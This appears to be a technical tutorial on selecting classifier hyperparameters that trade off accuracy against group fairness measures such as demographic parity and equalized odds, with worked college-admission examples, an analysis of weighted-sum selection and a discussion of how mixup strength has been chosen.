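# Choosing hyperparameters for both accuracy and fairness in classification

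## The two scores and the settings that move them

A classifier is a computer model that sorts cases into classes. A binary classifier has two classes, such as admit or reject, malignant or benign, likely to repay or not. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use such models on people, and may be legally or morally obliged to compare how they treat different groups, defined by sex, race or age for example. A classifier can be right most of the time and still heavily favour one group. Its accuracy and how differently it treats the groups both depend on its hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training. Choosing them means choosing a trade-off between accuracy and fairness, even if the developer looks only at accuracy. A common shortcut is to add an accuracy score to a fairness score and keep the setting with the highest total.

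Most classifiers first give each case a score between 0 and 1, then use a threshold to turn the score into a decision. *Decision-centric fairness* (2025), a paper on allocating scarce resources, gives a practical reason for keeping these steps separate. An organisation may learn only after training how many cases its fraud investigators can handle, and then move the threshold to fit.

During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) until the model's outputs fit examples with known answers. Hyperparameters include the learning rate (the size of each adjustment), the maximum depth of a decision tree, and the strength of mixup, which trains a model on weighted averages of pairs of examples.

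To compare settings, developers divide their data into three parts. They fit the parameters on the training set, rank the settings on the validation set, and hold back the test set until the choice is final. Chuang and Mroueh (2021), in *Fair Mixup*, split a census dataset 60/20/20, and so did Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, who trained 1,000 models on each of their main datasets. The separation matters for fairness as much as for accuracy. In Chuang and Mroueh's experiments, directly penalising the gap between groups beat their own method on the training data but lost to it on the test data.

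### Accuracy and the gaps between groups

Suppose a college uses a classifier to pick applicants for an advanced course. Its records come from a year when it admitted everyone, so they show whether each applicant passed. The validation set holds 200 applicants from each of two groups, and one trained classifier produces the following decisions.

| | Would pass, admitted | Would pass, rejected | Would fail, admitted | Would fail, rejected |
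|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 99 | 11 | 9 | 81 |
| Group 2 | 24 | 6 | 24 | 146 |

Accuracy, A, is the share of cases that the classifier gets right. Here it admits 123 people who would pass and rejects 227 who would fail:

A = (99 + 81 + 24 + 146) / 400 = 0.875

The simplest fairness measure ignores who would pass and compares admission rates. Demographic parity holds when both groups receive the positive decision at the same rate. Where they do not, Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, define the demographic parity gap as the absolute difference. With Ŷ for the decision and G for the group:

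ΔDP = |P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = 2)|

The classifier admits 108 of 200 applicants from group 1 and 48 of 200 from group 2, so the demographic parity gap is ΔDP = 0.54 − 0.24 = 0.30. Subtracting the gap from one gives a fairness score, F = 0.70, which rises as the two admission rates get closer. Some studies instead divide one rate by the other, as in the American "80% rule" for disparate impact. For the same decisions, that ratio is 0.24/0.54, or about 0.44.

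Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, takes the true label into account. It requires equal true positive rates (the share admitted among those who would pass) and equal false positive rates (the share admitted among those who would fail) across groups. The true positive rates in the table are 99/110 = 0.90 and 24/30 = 0.80, which differ by 0.10. The false positive rates are 9/90 = 0.10 and 24/170 = 0.14, which differ by 0.04.

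Researchers do not agree on how to turn these differences into one number, ΔEO. Chuang and Mroueh add them:

ΔEO (sum) = |TPR₁ − TPR₂| + |FPR₁ − FPR₂| = 0.14

Cruz and Hardt take the larger:

ΔEO (maximum) = max(|TPR₁ − TPR₂|, |FPR₁ − FPR₂|) = 0.10

*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, 2026) averages over the classes, which gives 0.07, and reports one minus the result. The same 400 decisions therefore score 0.86, 0.90 or 0.93 on equalized odds depending on the convention, so a ΔEO figure is hard to interpret without its formula.

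### Why the goals can conflict

In the college's records, the base rates, meaning the shares of each group who would pass, are 55% for group 1 and 15% for group 2. A perfect classifier would admit everyone who would pass and nobody who would fail, so its accuracy would be 1 and its ΔDP would be 0.40. Its F would be 0.60, which is worse than that of the flawed classifier in the table. But its equalized odds gap would be zero, because it makes no errors in either group. Whether accuracy and fairness conflict here therefore depends on which fairness measure the college picks.

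Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity rules out the ideal predictor whenever the true label is correlated with group membership. They also object that a classifier can satisfy parity by picking qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, provided the percentages match. The table shows a similar problem. The gap is smaller than the 0.40 of a perfect classifier, but half of the 48 people admitted from group 2 would fail the course.

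Zhao and Gordon worked out the price of exact parity. If a classifier admits both groups at the same rate, its error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference in base rates. The reasoning is short. Say the college admits a share p of each group. In group 1, where 55% would pass, the admission rate misses the base rate by |p − 0.55|, and every point of that miss is at least one point of error. In group 2 the miss is |p − 0.15|. No value of p brings the two misses below 0.40 in total. With groups of equal size the average error is then at least 0.20, and accuracy can reach 0.80 at most. The same arithmetic covers partial parity. For gaps up to 0.40,

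A ≤ 1 − (0.40 − ΔDP)/2

so a college that tolerates a gap of 0.20 could in principle reach an accuracy of 0.90.

The bound constrains the sum of the two groups' error rates, not overall accuracy, which can stay high even when matching admission rates causes many errors in a small group. If group 2 made up only 5% of applicants, a classifier could be perfect on group 1, admit 55% of group 2 to match group 1's rate, and be wrong about 40% of group 2. Its overall accuracy would still be 0.98.

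All of these effects come from the base rates, which are a property of the data, not the training method. In *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024) compare two imaginary crime datasets, one with equal rates across racial groups and one in which a single group has a much higher rate for historical reasons. A model that ignores race loses more accuracy on the second, so they argue against setting the same maximum gap for every dataset.

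Equalized odds avoids this conflict but not others. Classifiers often make more mistakes in the group with less data, and closing the gap can then mean giving up accuracy in the group that the model classifies well. The measure also treats the recorded labels as correct. If a prejudiced examiner decided who passed, a classifier that reproduces those results perfectly has a ΔEO of zero. Perrone, Donini and colleagues (2020) observe in *Fair Bayesian Optimization* that there is no consensus on the right definition of fairness, and they think that people have to make the choice, not an automatic procedure.

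### Gaps in scores and gaps in decisions

The gaps in the college example compare decisions. Many papers instead use the symbol ΔDP for the difference between the groups' average scores before any threshold is applied. *Retiring ΔDP* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found both versions in wide use. *FairSplit* (2026) uses both. Its theorem bounds the gap in continuous outputs, while its experiments report the gap in predicted classes.

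The score gap and the decision gap can differ widely. In an appendix, Chuang and Mroueh describe a classifier that gives a score of 1 to 60% of one group and 0 to the other 40%, and gives 0.6 to everyone in the second group. Both groups average 0.6, so the score gap is zero. But at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts 60% of the first group and all of the second, a decision gap of 0.40. At 0.7, it accepts 60% of the first group and none of the second, a gap of 0.60 in the opposite direction. Chuang and Mroueh address this by averaging the decision gap over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives about 0.47 here.

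A weakness of the decision gap is that it describes only one threshold. Han and colleagues give an example with two people in each group, scoring 0.35 and 0.55 in one and 0.45 and 0.65 in the other. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier accepts one person from each group and the gap is zero. At 0.6, it accepts only the person with 0.65, and the gap is 0.5. They prefer to compare the whole distribution of scores, which protects an organisation that expects to move its threshold. For a college that has settled on one threshold, the decision gap is still the measure that describes what happens to applicants.

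Score gaps remain in use because they are easy to train on. Average scores change smoothly with the model's parameters, whereas a decision flips only when a score crosses the threshold, so a tiny change in the parameters usually changes no decisions and gives gradient-based training no signal. *Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (2026) describes training on smooth stand-ins as the dominant approach and examines when it leads to a valid solution of the original problem, which is not guaranteed in general. *Online Augmented Plug-in Inference for Multi-group Fair Prediction* (2026), which uses such a stand-in, cautions that shrinking the penalty need not shrink the gap in decisions. Whatever a developer trains on, the gap that matters for choosing between settings is the one in the decisions the model will actually make.

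### Domination and the frontier

Suppose the college trains its classifier with several settings and each time measures A and F on the validation set, with F based on ΔDP. Model Q is the one in the table.

| Model | A | F |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| Q | 0.875 | 0.70 |
| R | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| S | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| T | 0.65 | 1.00 |

On a chart of these models with accuracy increasing to the right and fairness increasing upward, P is furthest right and lowest. Q, R and T follow in a line that climbs to the left. S is just below R and slightly to its left, so R is both more accurate and fairer. One model dominates another when it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. R therefore dominates S, and someone who cares only about these two scores has no reason to use S.

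Neither P nor R dominates the other, since each is better on one goal. Cruz and Hardt call such models incomparable. The frontier, or Pareto front, consists of the models that no other available model dominates, here P, Q, R and T.

T is on the frontier, although it is useless because it rejects every applicant. It is right about the 260 people who would fail, and its admission rates are equal because both are zero. It also has no equalized odds gap because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, a constant predictor always satisfies their criterion.

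Taufiq and colleagues define the same curve from the other side, as the smallest gap that any model in a given class can reach while keeping accuracy at or above some level ψ:

τ(ψ) = min ΔDP(h), over models h with A(h) ≥ ψ

Among the college's five models, the smallest gap at an accuracy of 0.85 or more is Q's 0.30. The definition of the frontier refers to all the models that a method could produce, measured on the whole population. The college has five models and 400 applicants, so its frontier is only an estimate, and a sixth setting might dominate any point on it. A model with equal admission rates and better accuracy would dominate even T, whose F is already at its maximum.

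### Ordinary settings move both scores

Some hyperparameters exist to improve fairness. The usual one is a penalty weight, λ, which multiplies a measure of the gap. The product is added to the training loss, which training minimizes. A larger λ trades more accuracy for a smaller gap. Developers can also set a different threshold for each group without changing the trained model.

But settings not designed to control fairness also shift the gap. Perrone and colleagues trained standard models with random hyperparameters, and without any fairness objective, to predict whether offenders would reoffend. For random forests (collections of decision trees), switching from one configuration to another lowered accuracy from 0.69 to 0.67 and unfairness from 0.13 to 0.04.

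Perrone and colleagues then looked for the settings responsible, using 1,000 trained configurations for each pairing of algorithm and dataset and a method that divides the variation in the demographic parity gap among the hyperparameters. The most important hyperparameters tended to control regularisation, meaning the limits that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. For random forests, this was the maximum depth of the trees. The researchers conjecture that a more regularised model is less able to tell the groups apart. By their own argument, though, too much regularisation is a danger because it can shrink a linear model's weights to zero. The model then gives everyone the same answer, as the college's model T does, and every gap disappears.

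Hyperparameters still affect fairness after the algorithm has been chosen. *Fairness-aware Configuration of Machine Learning Libraries* (2022) analysed 180 sets of search results for each learning algorithm, covering six training tasks, and found that some configurations systematically amplify or suppress bias on more than one dataset.

Tan and colleagues ran a larger comparison, using seven image datasets and more than 10,000 hours of A100 graphics processor time. They varied the batch size, the depth of the network, and the optimizer, which is the rule for adjusting parameters during training. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs grouped by background, replacing the Adam optimizer with Adagrad improved both accuracy, from 0.856 to 0.878, and the equalized odds score, from 0.665 to 0.740. On HAM10000, a set of skin images with age as the sensitive attribute, replacing SGD with Adam raised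 the demographic parity score from 0.822 to 0.877 but lowered AUC, the chance that the model ranks a malignant case above a benign one, from 0.884 to 0.865. This looks like a trade-off between fairness and accuracy, but the evidence is weak because scores on HAM10000 varied so much between repeated runs.

Across all datasets and measures, the optimizer produced a wider spread than either batch size or depth in 23 of 35 comparisons. Tan and colleagues therefore advise developers to tune the optimizer and learning rate first and to fix a moderate network size. This is a sensible default, but their results on Waterbirds are a large exception. Going from 18 to 50 layers on that dataset raised accuracy from 0.856 to 0.903 and the equalized odds score from 0.665 to 0.806, larger gains than any change of optimizer produced.

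## What the sum of accuracy and fairness rewards

The simplest combined score is A + F, where F is again one minus the demographic parity gap. Suppose the college, whose two groups are equal in size with base rates of 55% and 15%, tries three values of one hyperparameter, such as the strength of mixup, which researchers have sometimes chosen with a sum of this kind. The results below are invented.

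| Setting | A | ΔDP | F | A + F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| Medium | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 1.54 |
| Strong | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.60 |

A developer who ranks settings by the total picks the strong one. Compared with the weak setting, it makes 80 more wrong decisions per 400 applicants and narrows the difference in admission rates from 40 percentage points to 10. Some colleges might accept that trade-off, but the total of 1.60 doesn't show it. A perfect classifier, with an F of 0.60, has the same total, even though the strong setting misclassifies 120 of every 400 applicants.

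In practice too, models with similar totals can perform differently. In *Promoting Fairness through Hyperparameter Optimization*, Cruz, Saleiro and colleagues (2021) tuned models to detect fraudulent bank account applications. Their combined score gave equal weight to recall (the share of frauds caught) and a fairness ratio, the lowest false positive rate in any age group divided by the highest. On the test data, one search method averaged a recall of 0.526 and a fairness ratio of 0.813, and another averaged 0.626 and 0.686. The totals are 1.34 and 1.31, but the second method's models catch, on average, ten more frauds in every hundred.

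### A model that refuses everyone

The college can get a total above 1.60 without training anything. Model T, which rejects every applicant, scores 0.65 + 1 = 1.65. This is higher than the totals for all three settings and the perfect classifier, and it is the highest of the five models P to T.

This gives a general test. Let m be the majority share, meaning the share of cases that have the more common label. A constant classifier that gives everyone this label has A = m and F = 1. Another model has a higher total only if A + 1 − ΔDP > m + 1, which simplifies to

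A − ΔDP > m

A model scores higher than the constant classifier only if its gain in accuracy over that classifier is larger than its gap. For the weak, medium and strong settings, A − ΔDP is 0.50, 0.54 and 0.60, all below the constant classifier's 0.65. Since accuracy cannot exceed 1, a model whose gap is 1 − m or more cannot score higher than the constant classifier. For the college, that limit is 0.35, and the perfect classifier has a gap of 0.40, so even it scores lower than the constant classifier.

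The limit is tighter when one label is rare. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists the share of the majority label in five datasets common in fairness research.

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Majority share, m | Limit on ΔDP, 1 − m |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Reoffending | 0.545 | 0.455 |
| German | Good credit | 0.700 | 0.300 |
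| Adult | Income above $50,000 | 0.752 | 0.248 |
| MEPS | Use of medical care | 0.828 | 0.172 |
| Bank | Whether a customer subscribes | 0.873 | 0.127 |

On Bank, a model with 92% accuracy scores lower than the constant classifier if its positive rates for two age groups differ by five percentage points. On Adult, 31% of men and 11% of women have high incomes, so even a perfect classifier would score only slightly higher than the constant classifier, 0.80 against 0.752.

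On Adult, real classifiers often have a lower A − ΔDP than a constant classifier that predicts a low income for everybody, which scores about 0.75, the majority share. In *Minimax Optimal Fair Classification with Bounded Demographic Disparity*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) predicted income from age, years of education and weekly working hours, under eight different caps on the demographic parity gap between men and women. Under the loosest cap, their classifier had an accuracy of 0.808 and a gap of 0.135, so A − ΔDP was 0.673. Under a cap of zero, accuracy was 0.791 and the gap was 0.008, so A − ΔDP was 0.783. Only the classifiers under the three tightest caps scored higher than the constant classifier. The other five scored lower, although they were about five percentage points more accurate than it.

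The same problem arises with equalized odds, because a constant classifier has no equalized odds gap either. The test therefore also applies with ΔEO in place of ΔDP, but the results can be very different. Model Q has an accuracy of 0.875 and a ΔDP of 0.30. Subtracting ΔDP from accuracy gives 0.575, which is below 0.65, so the model fails. Subtracting its ΔEO of 0.10 (the maximum convention) instead gives 0.775, so it passes. A perfect classifier always passes with ΔEO.

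Replacing accuracy with another performance measure can also help. Cruz and colleagues' score used recall, which is zero for a model that flags nobody, even though such a model is right about every honest applicant. Balanced accuracy, the average of the true positive and true negative rates, is 0.5 for any constant classifier. Requiring a minimum accuracy above the constant model's would exclude that model.

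### The exchange rate

Refusing everyone sacrifices accuracy for fairness to an extreme degree. The unweighted sum of the two also rewards much smaller trades of this kind, and a short derivation shows how many.

Suppose a model admits group 2 at a lower rate than group 1, and group 2 makes up a share q of all applicants. The developer changes the decisions for a fraction x of group 2 from rejection to admission, where x is no larger than the gap. Group 2's admission rate rises by x, so ΔDP falls by x and F rises by x. The changed decisions concern a share qx of all applicants. Even if every one of them was right before and is wrong now, accuracy falls by only qx. Therefore

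change in (A + F) ≥ x − qx = x(1 − q)

This is positive for any group smaller than the whole population. The developer can repeat the step, and the total keeps rising until the gap is zero. The argument also works if the developer turns admissions into rejections in the group with the higher rate.

With an accuracy weight w, the score is wA + (1 − w)F and the same step changes it by at least (1 − w)x − wqx. That is positive whenever

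w < 1/(1 + q)

For groups of equal size, q = 0.5 and the threshold is 0.667. If one group makes up a tenth of the population, q = 0.1 and the threshold is 0.909. A weight of w = 0.9, which counts accuracy nine times as much as fairness, is still below this threshold, so the score rises until the gap closes completely.

Among 400 applicants, one wrong decision lowers accuracy by 1/400. In a group of 200, one extra admission narrows the gap in admission rates by 1/200, which raises the plain sum as much as two correct decisions would. The admission can cause at most one error, so the sum rises even if the admission is wrong. In a group of 40, one extra admission narrows the gap enough to raise the sum as much as ten correct decisions would.

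To close Model Q's gap of 0.30, the college must admit 60 more people from group 2. If it draws them at random from the 152 it rejected, 6 of whom would pass, it can expect to admit about 2 who would pass and 58 who would fail. Accuracy falls from 0.875 to about 0.737. The loss of 0.138 is within the bound of 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.15, and the total rises from 1.575 to about 1.737.

A theorem that Zeng and colleagues use leads to the same threshold by another route. The most accurate classifier under a cap on ΔDP admits people whose probability of a positive label is above a threshold for their group:

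1/2 + t/(2p₁) for the group with the higher rate, 1/2 − t/(2p₂) for the other

Here p₁ and p₂ are the groups' population shares, and t is the accuracy that the classifier gives up for each unit of gap it removes. A weighted sum fixes t in advance, because maximising wA + (1 − w)F is the same as maximising A − tΔDP with t = (1 − w)/w. When t reaches the smaller group's share q, that group's threshold has moved from 1/2 to 0 or 1, and the classifier would accept or reject practically the entire group. The gap must have closed by then. So no gap remains once (1 − w)/w exceeds q, which is the condition w < 1/(1 + q) again. The plain sum sets t = 1, which is more than any group's share.

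The derivation assumes two groups, a fairness score based on the absolute difference in admission rates, and an accuracy score that counts all errors equally. It does not apply to equalized odds, where admitting someone who would pass can both correct an error and narrow the gap in true positive rates.

It also assumes that the college may adjust decisions by group. To do so, the college must know each applicant's group when it decides, which the law or its own policy may forbid. A search over three strengths of one setting also cannot return an adjusted model, so the sum can only choose among the three unadjusted ones. If adjustment is allowed, closing the weak setting's gap of 0.40 lowers accuracy by at most 0.20. The resulting model has A of at least 0.70 and F = 1, so it dominates the strong setting.

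The bound is a worst case, and improving fairness often reduces accuracy by much less. In Zeng and colleagues' results on Adult, reducing the gap from 0.135 to 0.008 lowered accuracy by 0.017, or about 0.13 per unit of gap. Many organisations would accept that loss. But the plain sum would have led to the same choice even if the loss had been seven times as large, so its support for parity on Adult doesn't show whether the loss there is small.

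### Whose decisions change

The same derivation applies if the college closes Q's gap by rejecting 60 of the 108 applicants it had admitted from group 1, instead of admitting 60 more from group 2. If it chose the 60 at random, on average 55 of them would have passed and 5 would have failed. Accuracy would fall to 0.75 and the total would be 1.75, slightly more than the 1.737 from admitting more of group 2. The plain sum therefore favours rejecting capable applicants from group 1, even though nobody in group 2 gains a place.

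Q classifies 90% of group 1 and 85% of group 2 correctly. The rejections reduce accuracy in group 1 to 65% and leave it unchanged in group 2. In *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026) found a similar problem in trained models. They fitted logistic regressions to three samples of American employment data and gradually increased the weight on a penalty for treating similar individuals differently. The models moved well away from the frontier of the two sexes' losses, so other models could have served one sex better without serving the other worse. A model can be on the frontier for overall accuracy and F and still be dominated when each group's performance counts as a separate goal.

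When the groups differ in size, changing the smaller group's decisions usually closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy. If group 2 made up a tenth of applicants, closing a gap of 0.40 by changing its decisions would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.04, compared with up to 0.36 if group 1's decisions were changed instead. *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness* (2022) reaches the same conclusion for optimal classifiers, where how far each group's threshold shifts depends on the group's size. With population shares of 0.1 and 0.9, the formula above moves the smaller group's threshold nine times as far as the larger group's. Members of a small minority would then bear most of the new errors, either as places on a course they are likely to fail or as rejections they did not deserve, while overall accuracy would hardly change.

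### Settings that no weight selects

A developer who prefers the medium setting cannot get it by changing the weight w. Medium beats strong only if 0.10w > 0.16(1 − w), which requires w above 0.615, and it beats weak only if 0.14(1 − w) > 0.10w, which requires w below 0.583. As w rises from 0 to 1, the highest-scoring setting switches directly from strong to weak at w = 0.60.

Yet neither of the other settings dominates medium, and a college could reasonably want its 80% accuracy and gap of 0.26. On a chart of fairness against accuracy, all points with the same weighted score lie on a straight line whose slope depends on w, and lines further out have higher scores. The segment from weak to strong passes through F = 0.75 at an accuracy of 0.80, just above medium at F = 0.74. Whatever the value of w, either weak or strong therefore scores higher than medium.

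A frontier without such dents is convex. (The term fits charts of error against unfairness, where lower is better and the curve bows toward the bottom left corner.) A weighted sum can reach every part of a convex frontier, but it cannot reach a point inside a dent. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, observe that this limitation extends well beyond model selection. Most methods that enforce fairness during training minimise

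error + λ × unfairness

which is a weighted sum with λ = (1 − w)/w. Trying many values of the penalty weight λ therefore misses the same regions. Wei and Niethammer use Chebyshev scores instead, which can reach them.

*Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) shows how abrupt the failure can be. On a frontier that was one continuous dent, a sweep through the weights selected only the two endpoints. As w changes gradually on such a frontier, the chosen model jumps from one endpoint to the other.

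*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which both goals are kinds of fairness. Three policies have these gaps in actions and outcomes, respectively: (0, 0.70), (0.40, 0.66) and (1, 0.50). Lower is better, and no policy dominates another. Yet no weighted sum of the gaps selects the middle policy, because with weights that add to 1, the weight on the action gap would have to be both below 0.091 and above 0.211. The argument holds for these three points, although the paper's data model implies an outcome gap of 0.90 for the last policy, not 0.50.

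Dents in the trade-off curve come from a limited set of candidates. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, proved that the best possible trade-off between error and the demographic parity gap is convex if the candidates include every classifier, even randomised ones. They note that each further equal reduction in the gap therefore lowers accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

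Randomising decisions can always fill a dent in the trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Suppose the college uses the weak setting but overrides a random 35% of its decisions with a rejection. Expected accuracy is 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.8125, and the gap shrinks to 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.26. This is as fair as the medium setting and slightly more accurate. Overriding 75% of the decisions gives an accuracy of 0.7125 and a gap of 0.10, which beats the strong setting in the same way. Chen and colleagues describe a similar baseline that moves a model's predictions toward the majority class. Comparing a method with this baseline tests whether it improves fairness more than crudely sacrificing accuracy would.

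If the candidates include the model that refuses everyone, no weight selects the strong setting either. The constant model wins below w = 0.615 and the weak setting wins above it. But few colleges would want to use the randomised alternatives. Wei and Niethammer note that a completely random classifier is fair by almost every measure, but that people would still object to its arbitrariness. If randomised decisions are unacceptable, the dent remains, and medium is still a legitimate choice even though no weight selects it.

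Small differences can create or remove a dent. If medium had an F of 0.76 instead of 0.74, it would have the highest weighted sum for any w between 0.583 and 0.615. In a group of 200 people, that 0.02 difference in F is four admissions, which could easily be sampling error.

### When a sum is a reasonable choice

Cruz and colleagues describe most of the practical advantages of using a sum. Domination leaves many pairs of models incomparable, and the number of such pairs grows with the number of candidates, but a sum ranks all the models. Their search method, Fairband, needs a complete ranking because it discards weak candidates early. In its widest round, it trains 81 configurations on about 1% of the data, keeps the best third, triples the data, and repeats until one configuration is left. If both weights in the sum are positive, a dominated model can never have the highest score, because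 the model that dominates it scores higher.

Adding fairness to the sum takes little extra computation, because the developer calculates it from the same validation predictions as accuracy, with no additional training. The alternatives can require a lot of computation for large neural networks. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a review, attributes the dominance of weighted sums in deep learning to the poor scaling of evolutionary algorithms, which search for a whole frontier at once.

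Dents may also be uncommon in practice. Cruz and colleagues trained 10,000 configurations on each of three datasets and concluded from the plots that the frontier is "most often convex". Where it is convex, varying w recovers all of it. Plots are weak evidence, though, because a dent can be too small to see. Medium, for example, misses the line between weak and strong by only 0.01. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025) makes a more direct comparison on Adult, between a weighted sum and a method that does not need a convex frontier. The two frontiers looked similar. Covering the frontier with the weighted sum required trying more weights, and the other method's guarantee of optimal solutions applied only to the training data.

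Tanji and colleagues cite a theoretical guarantee for a related problem, weighted sums of the groups' losses, in which each group's loss is a separate goal. If those losses are convex functions of the model's parameters, and at least one is strictly convex, varying the weights recovers the whole frontier. Logistic regression can meet these conditions. The result does not cover a sum of accuracy and F, because both depend on decisions that flip at a threshold.

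None of this justifies equal weights, which Cruz and colleagues used by default. In their fraud experiments, adding fairness to Hyperband, the search method Fairband is based on, raised the fairness ratio on the test data from 0.352 to 0.813 but lowered recall from 0.684 to 0.526, so the bank would catch about 16 fewer of every hundred frauds. A version with adaptive weights lost much less recall. Whether the larger loss was worthwhile depends on the harm of missing a fraud and of wrongly rejecting a customer, and a default weight of 0.5 takes neither into account.

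A weighted sum is the right rule when the weights represent real prices. Cruz and colleagues give the example of an organisation that is willing to spend a fixed amount for each false positive it avoids in a disadvantaged group. The best model is then the one with the lowest total cost. Passing over the medium setting is no longer a fault, because it doesn't have the lowest total cost at any price.

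Such trade-offs are usually expressed in numbers of people, so the weight has to reflect the size of the group. Suppose the college would accept one more wrong decision for every two admissions that narrow the gap. With groups of equal size, this trade-off corresponds to w = 0.8, and the weak setting scores highest, at 0.84. For a group that makes up a tenth of applicants, the same trade-off requires a w of about 0.95.

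## How mixup strength has been chosen

Researchers have used the plain sum of accuracy and fairness to choose the strength of mixup, a technique that its inventors designed for accuracy alone. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, wanted to stop neural networks from memorising their training data. Their algorithm pairs up training examples at random, draws a mixing proportion t between 0 and 1, and trains the model on the weighted averages instead of the originals. With x for the features and y for the label of each example in a pair:

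x_new = t x₁ + (1 − t) x₂

y_new = t y₁ + (1 − t) y₂

Suppose the college knows each applicant's marks on two tests. One applicant scored 70 and 50 and passed the course (label 1). Another scored 60 and 60 and failed (label 0). With t = 0.7, the blend has marks of 67 and 53 and a label of 0.7. After training on many such blends, the model's score changes gradually between one example and the next.

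### The Beta(a, a) draw

The developer does not choose t directly. The algorithm draws it from a Beta(a, a) distribution, which is symmetric around one half, and the developer chooses a. The variance of t is

Var(t) = 1 / (4(2a + 1))

so a larger a keeps t closer to one half. The last column below gives the average share of whichever example contributes less to the blend.

| a | Variance of t | Average smaller share |
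|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.208 | 6% |
| 0.2 | 0.179 | 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.139 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.083 | 25% |
| 8 | 0.015 | 40% |
| 32 | 0.004 | 45% |

As a approaches 0, t is nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the blends become copies of original examples and mixup approaches ordinary training. At a = 1, every value of t is equally likely. At a = 32, most blends are close to half and half.

The value of a that gives the best accuracy varies widely between tasks. On ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, Zhang and colleagues found that values from 0.1 to 0.4 improved on ordinary training, while large values led to underfitting, where a model is too constrained to learn the patterns in its data. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images, they used a = 1. They also replaced some of the CIFAR-10 labels with random ones and tried values from 1 to 32. The best mixup results they list used a = 8 with 20%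 of the labels corrupted and a = 32 with 50% or 80%. The effect of mixup also depends on the network. On recordings of spoken commands, a = 0.2 cut one network's test error from 4.6% to 3.4% but raised a smaller network's from 10.3% to 11.3%.

Elsewhere, the mixup parameter *a* makes little difference. *Fused Gromov-Wasserstein Graph Mixup for Graph-level Classifications* (2023) compares values of 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2.5 in eight combinations of method and dataset. Each value had the highest accuracy in at least one combination. Within each combination, the highest and lowest accuracies differed by at most about 2.5 percentage points, and the spreads reported with the results range from about 1 to 4.6 points.

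The length of training also affects the comparison, so a value of a may look poor only because the network was trained for too long or too short a time. When Zhang and colleagues extended training on ImageNet from 90 to 200 passes through the data, the error of a network with a = 0.2 fell from 23.3% to 22.1%, while the same network without mixup did not improve. But too many passes can be harmful, according to *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023).

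### Other ways to have more mixup

"More mixup" could refer to three settings. The parameter a controls where new examples lie between two real ones. Some methods also have a penalty weight λ, which controls how strongly training discourages differences between groups along the path from one group to the other. The number of neighbours or synthetic points controls how much blended data is used in training and how much weight each part of the population gets.

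Papers also use the same symbols for different quantities. Mixup papers usually write α for the Beta parameter, but *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) uses α for the weight on a fairness penalty. Zhang and colleagues use λ for the mixing proportion, whereas Chuang and Mroueh use it for the penalty weight.

The amount of synthetic data alone can have a large effect. In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) divide the data into four subgroups by group and label and add synthetic examples to each separately. They show that if the synthetic data were perfect, adding examples to a subgroup would have the same effect as giving its existing members more weight.

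They tested this in simulations with 9,000 training examples, measuring accuracy and the gap in true positive rates on a test set with subgroups of equal size. Without synthetic data, the gap was 0.280 and accuracy was 0.619. They then used SMOTE, an older method that interpolates between neighbouring examples, to bring every subgroup up to the size of the largest. The gap fell to 0.214 and accuracy rose to 0.756. They also searched for the amounts of synthetic data that gave the smallest gap while lowering cross-validation accuracy by at most one percentage point compared with using none. This reduced the gap to 0.145, with an accuracy of 0.753. Since the number of synthetic points can matter this much, if an experiment changes both that number and a, we cannot attribute the result to either one.

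### Subgroup mixup

Navarro, Little and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentation via Subgroup Mixup for Improving Fairness*, adapted mixup by controlling which examples it pairs. They use the same four subgroups, which for the college are the people in each group who would pass and those who would fail. The developer picks a source subgroup, a target subgroup, a number of neighbours K, a number of new points, and a. The algorithm then repeats five steps until it has enough points:

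1. Pick a random example from the source subgroup.
2. Find the K examples in the target subgroup with the most similar features.
3. Draw one t from Beta(a, a).
4. Blend the features of the source example with those of each neighbour, giving the source a weight of 1 − t and the neighbour a weight of t.
5. Blend the labels and the group memberships in the same way, then round each to 0 or 1, with one half rounding up.

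Adding the new points to the original training data doubled its size in the experiments. Navarro and colleagues suggest using an underrepresented subgroup as the source. The choice of target depends on the problem. Mixing across groups within one label encourages the model to treat similar people in the two groups alike, while mixing across labels within one group sharpens the boundary between passing and failing for that group.

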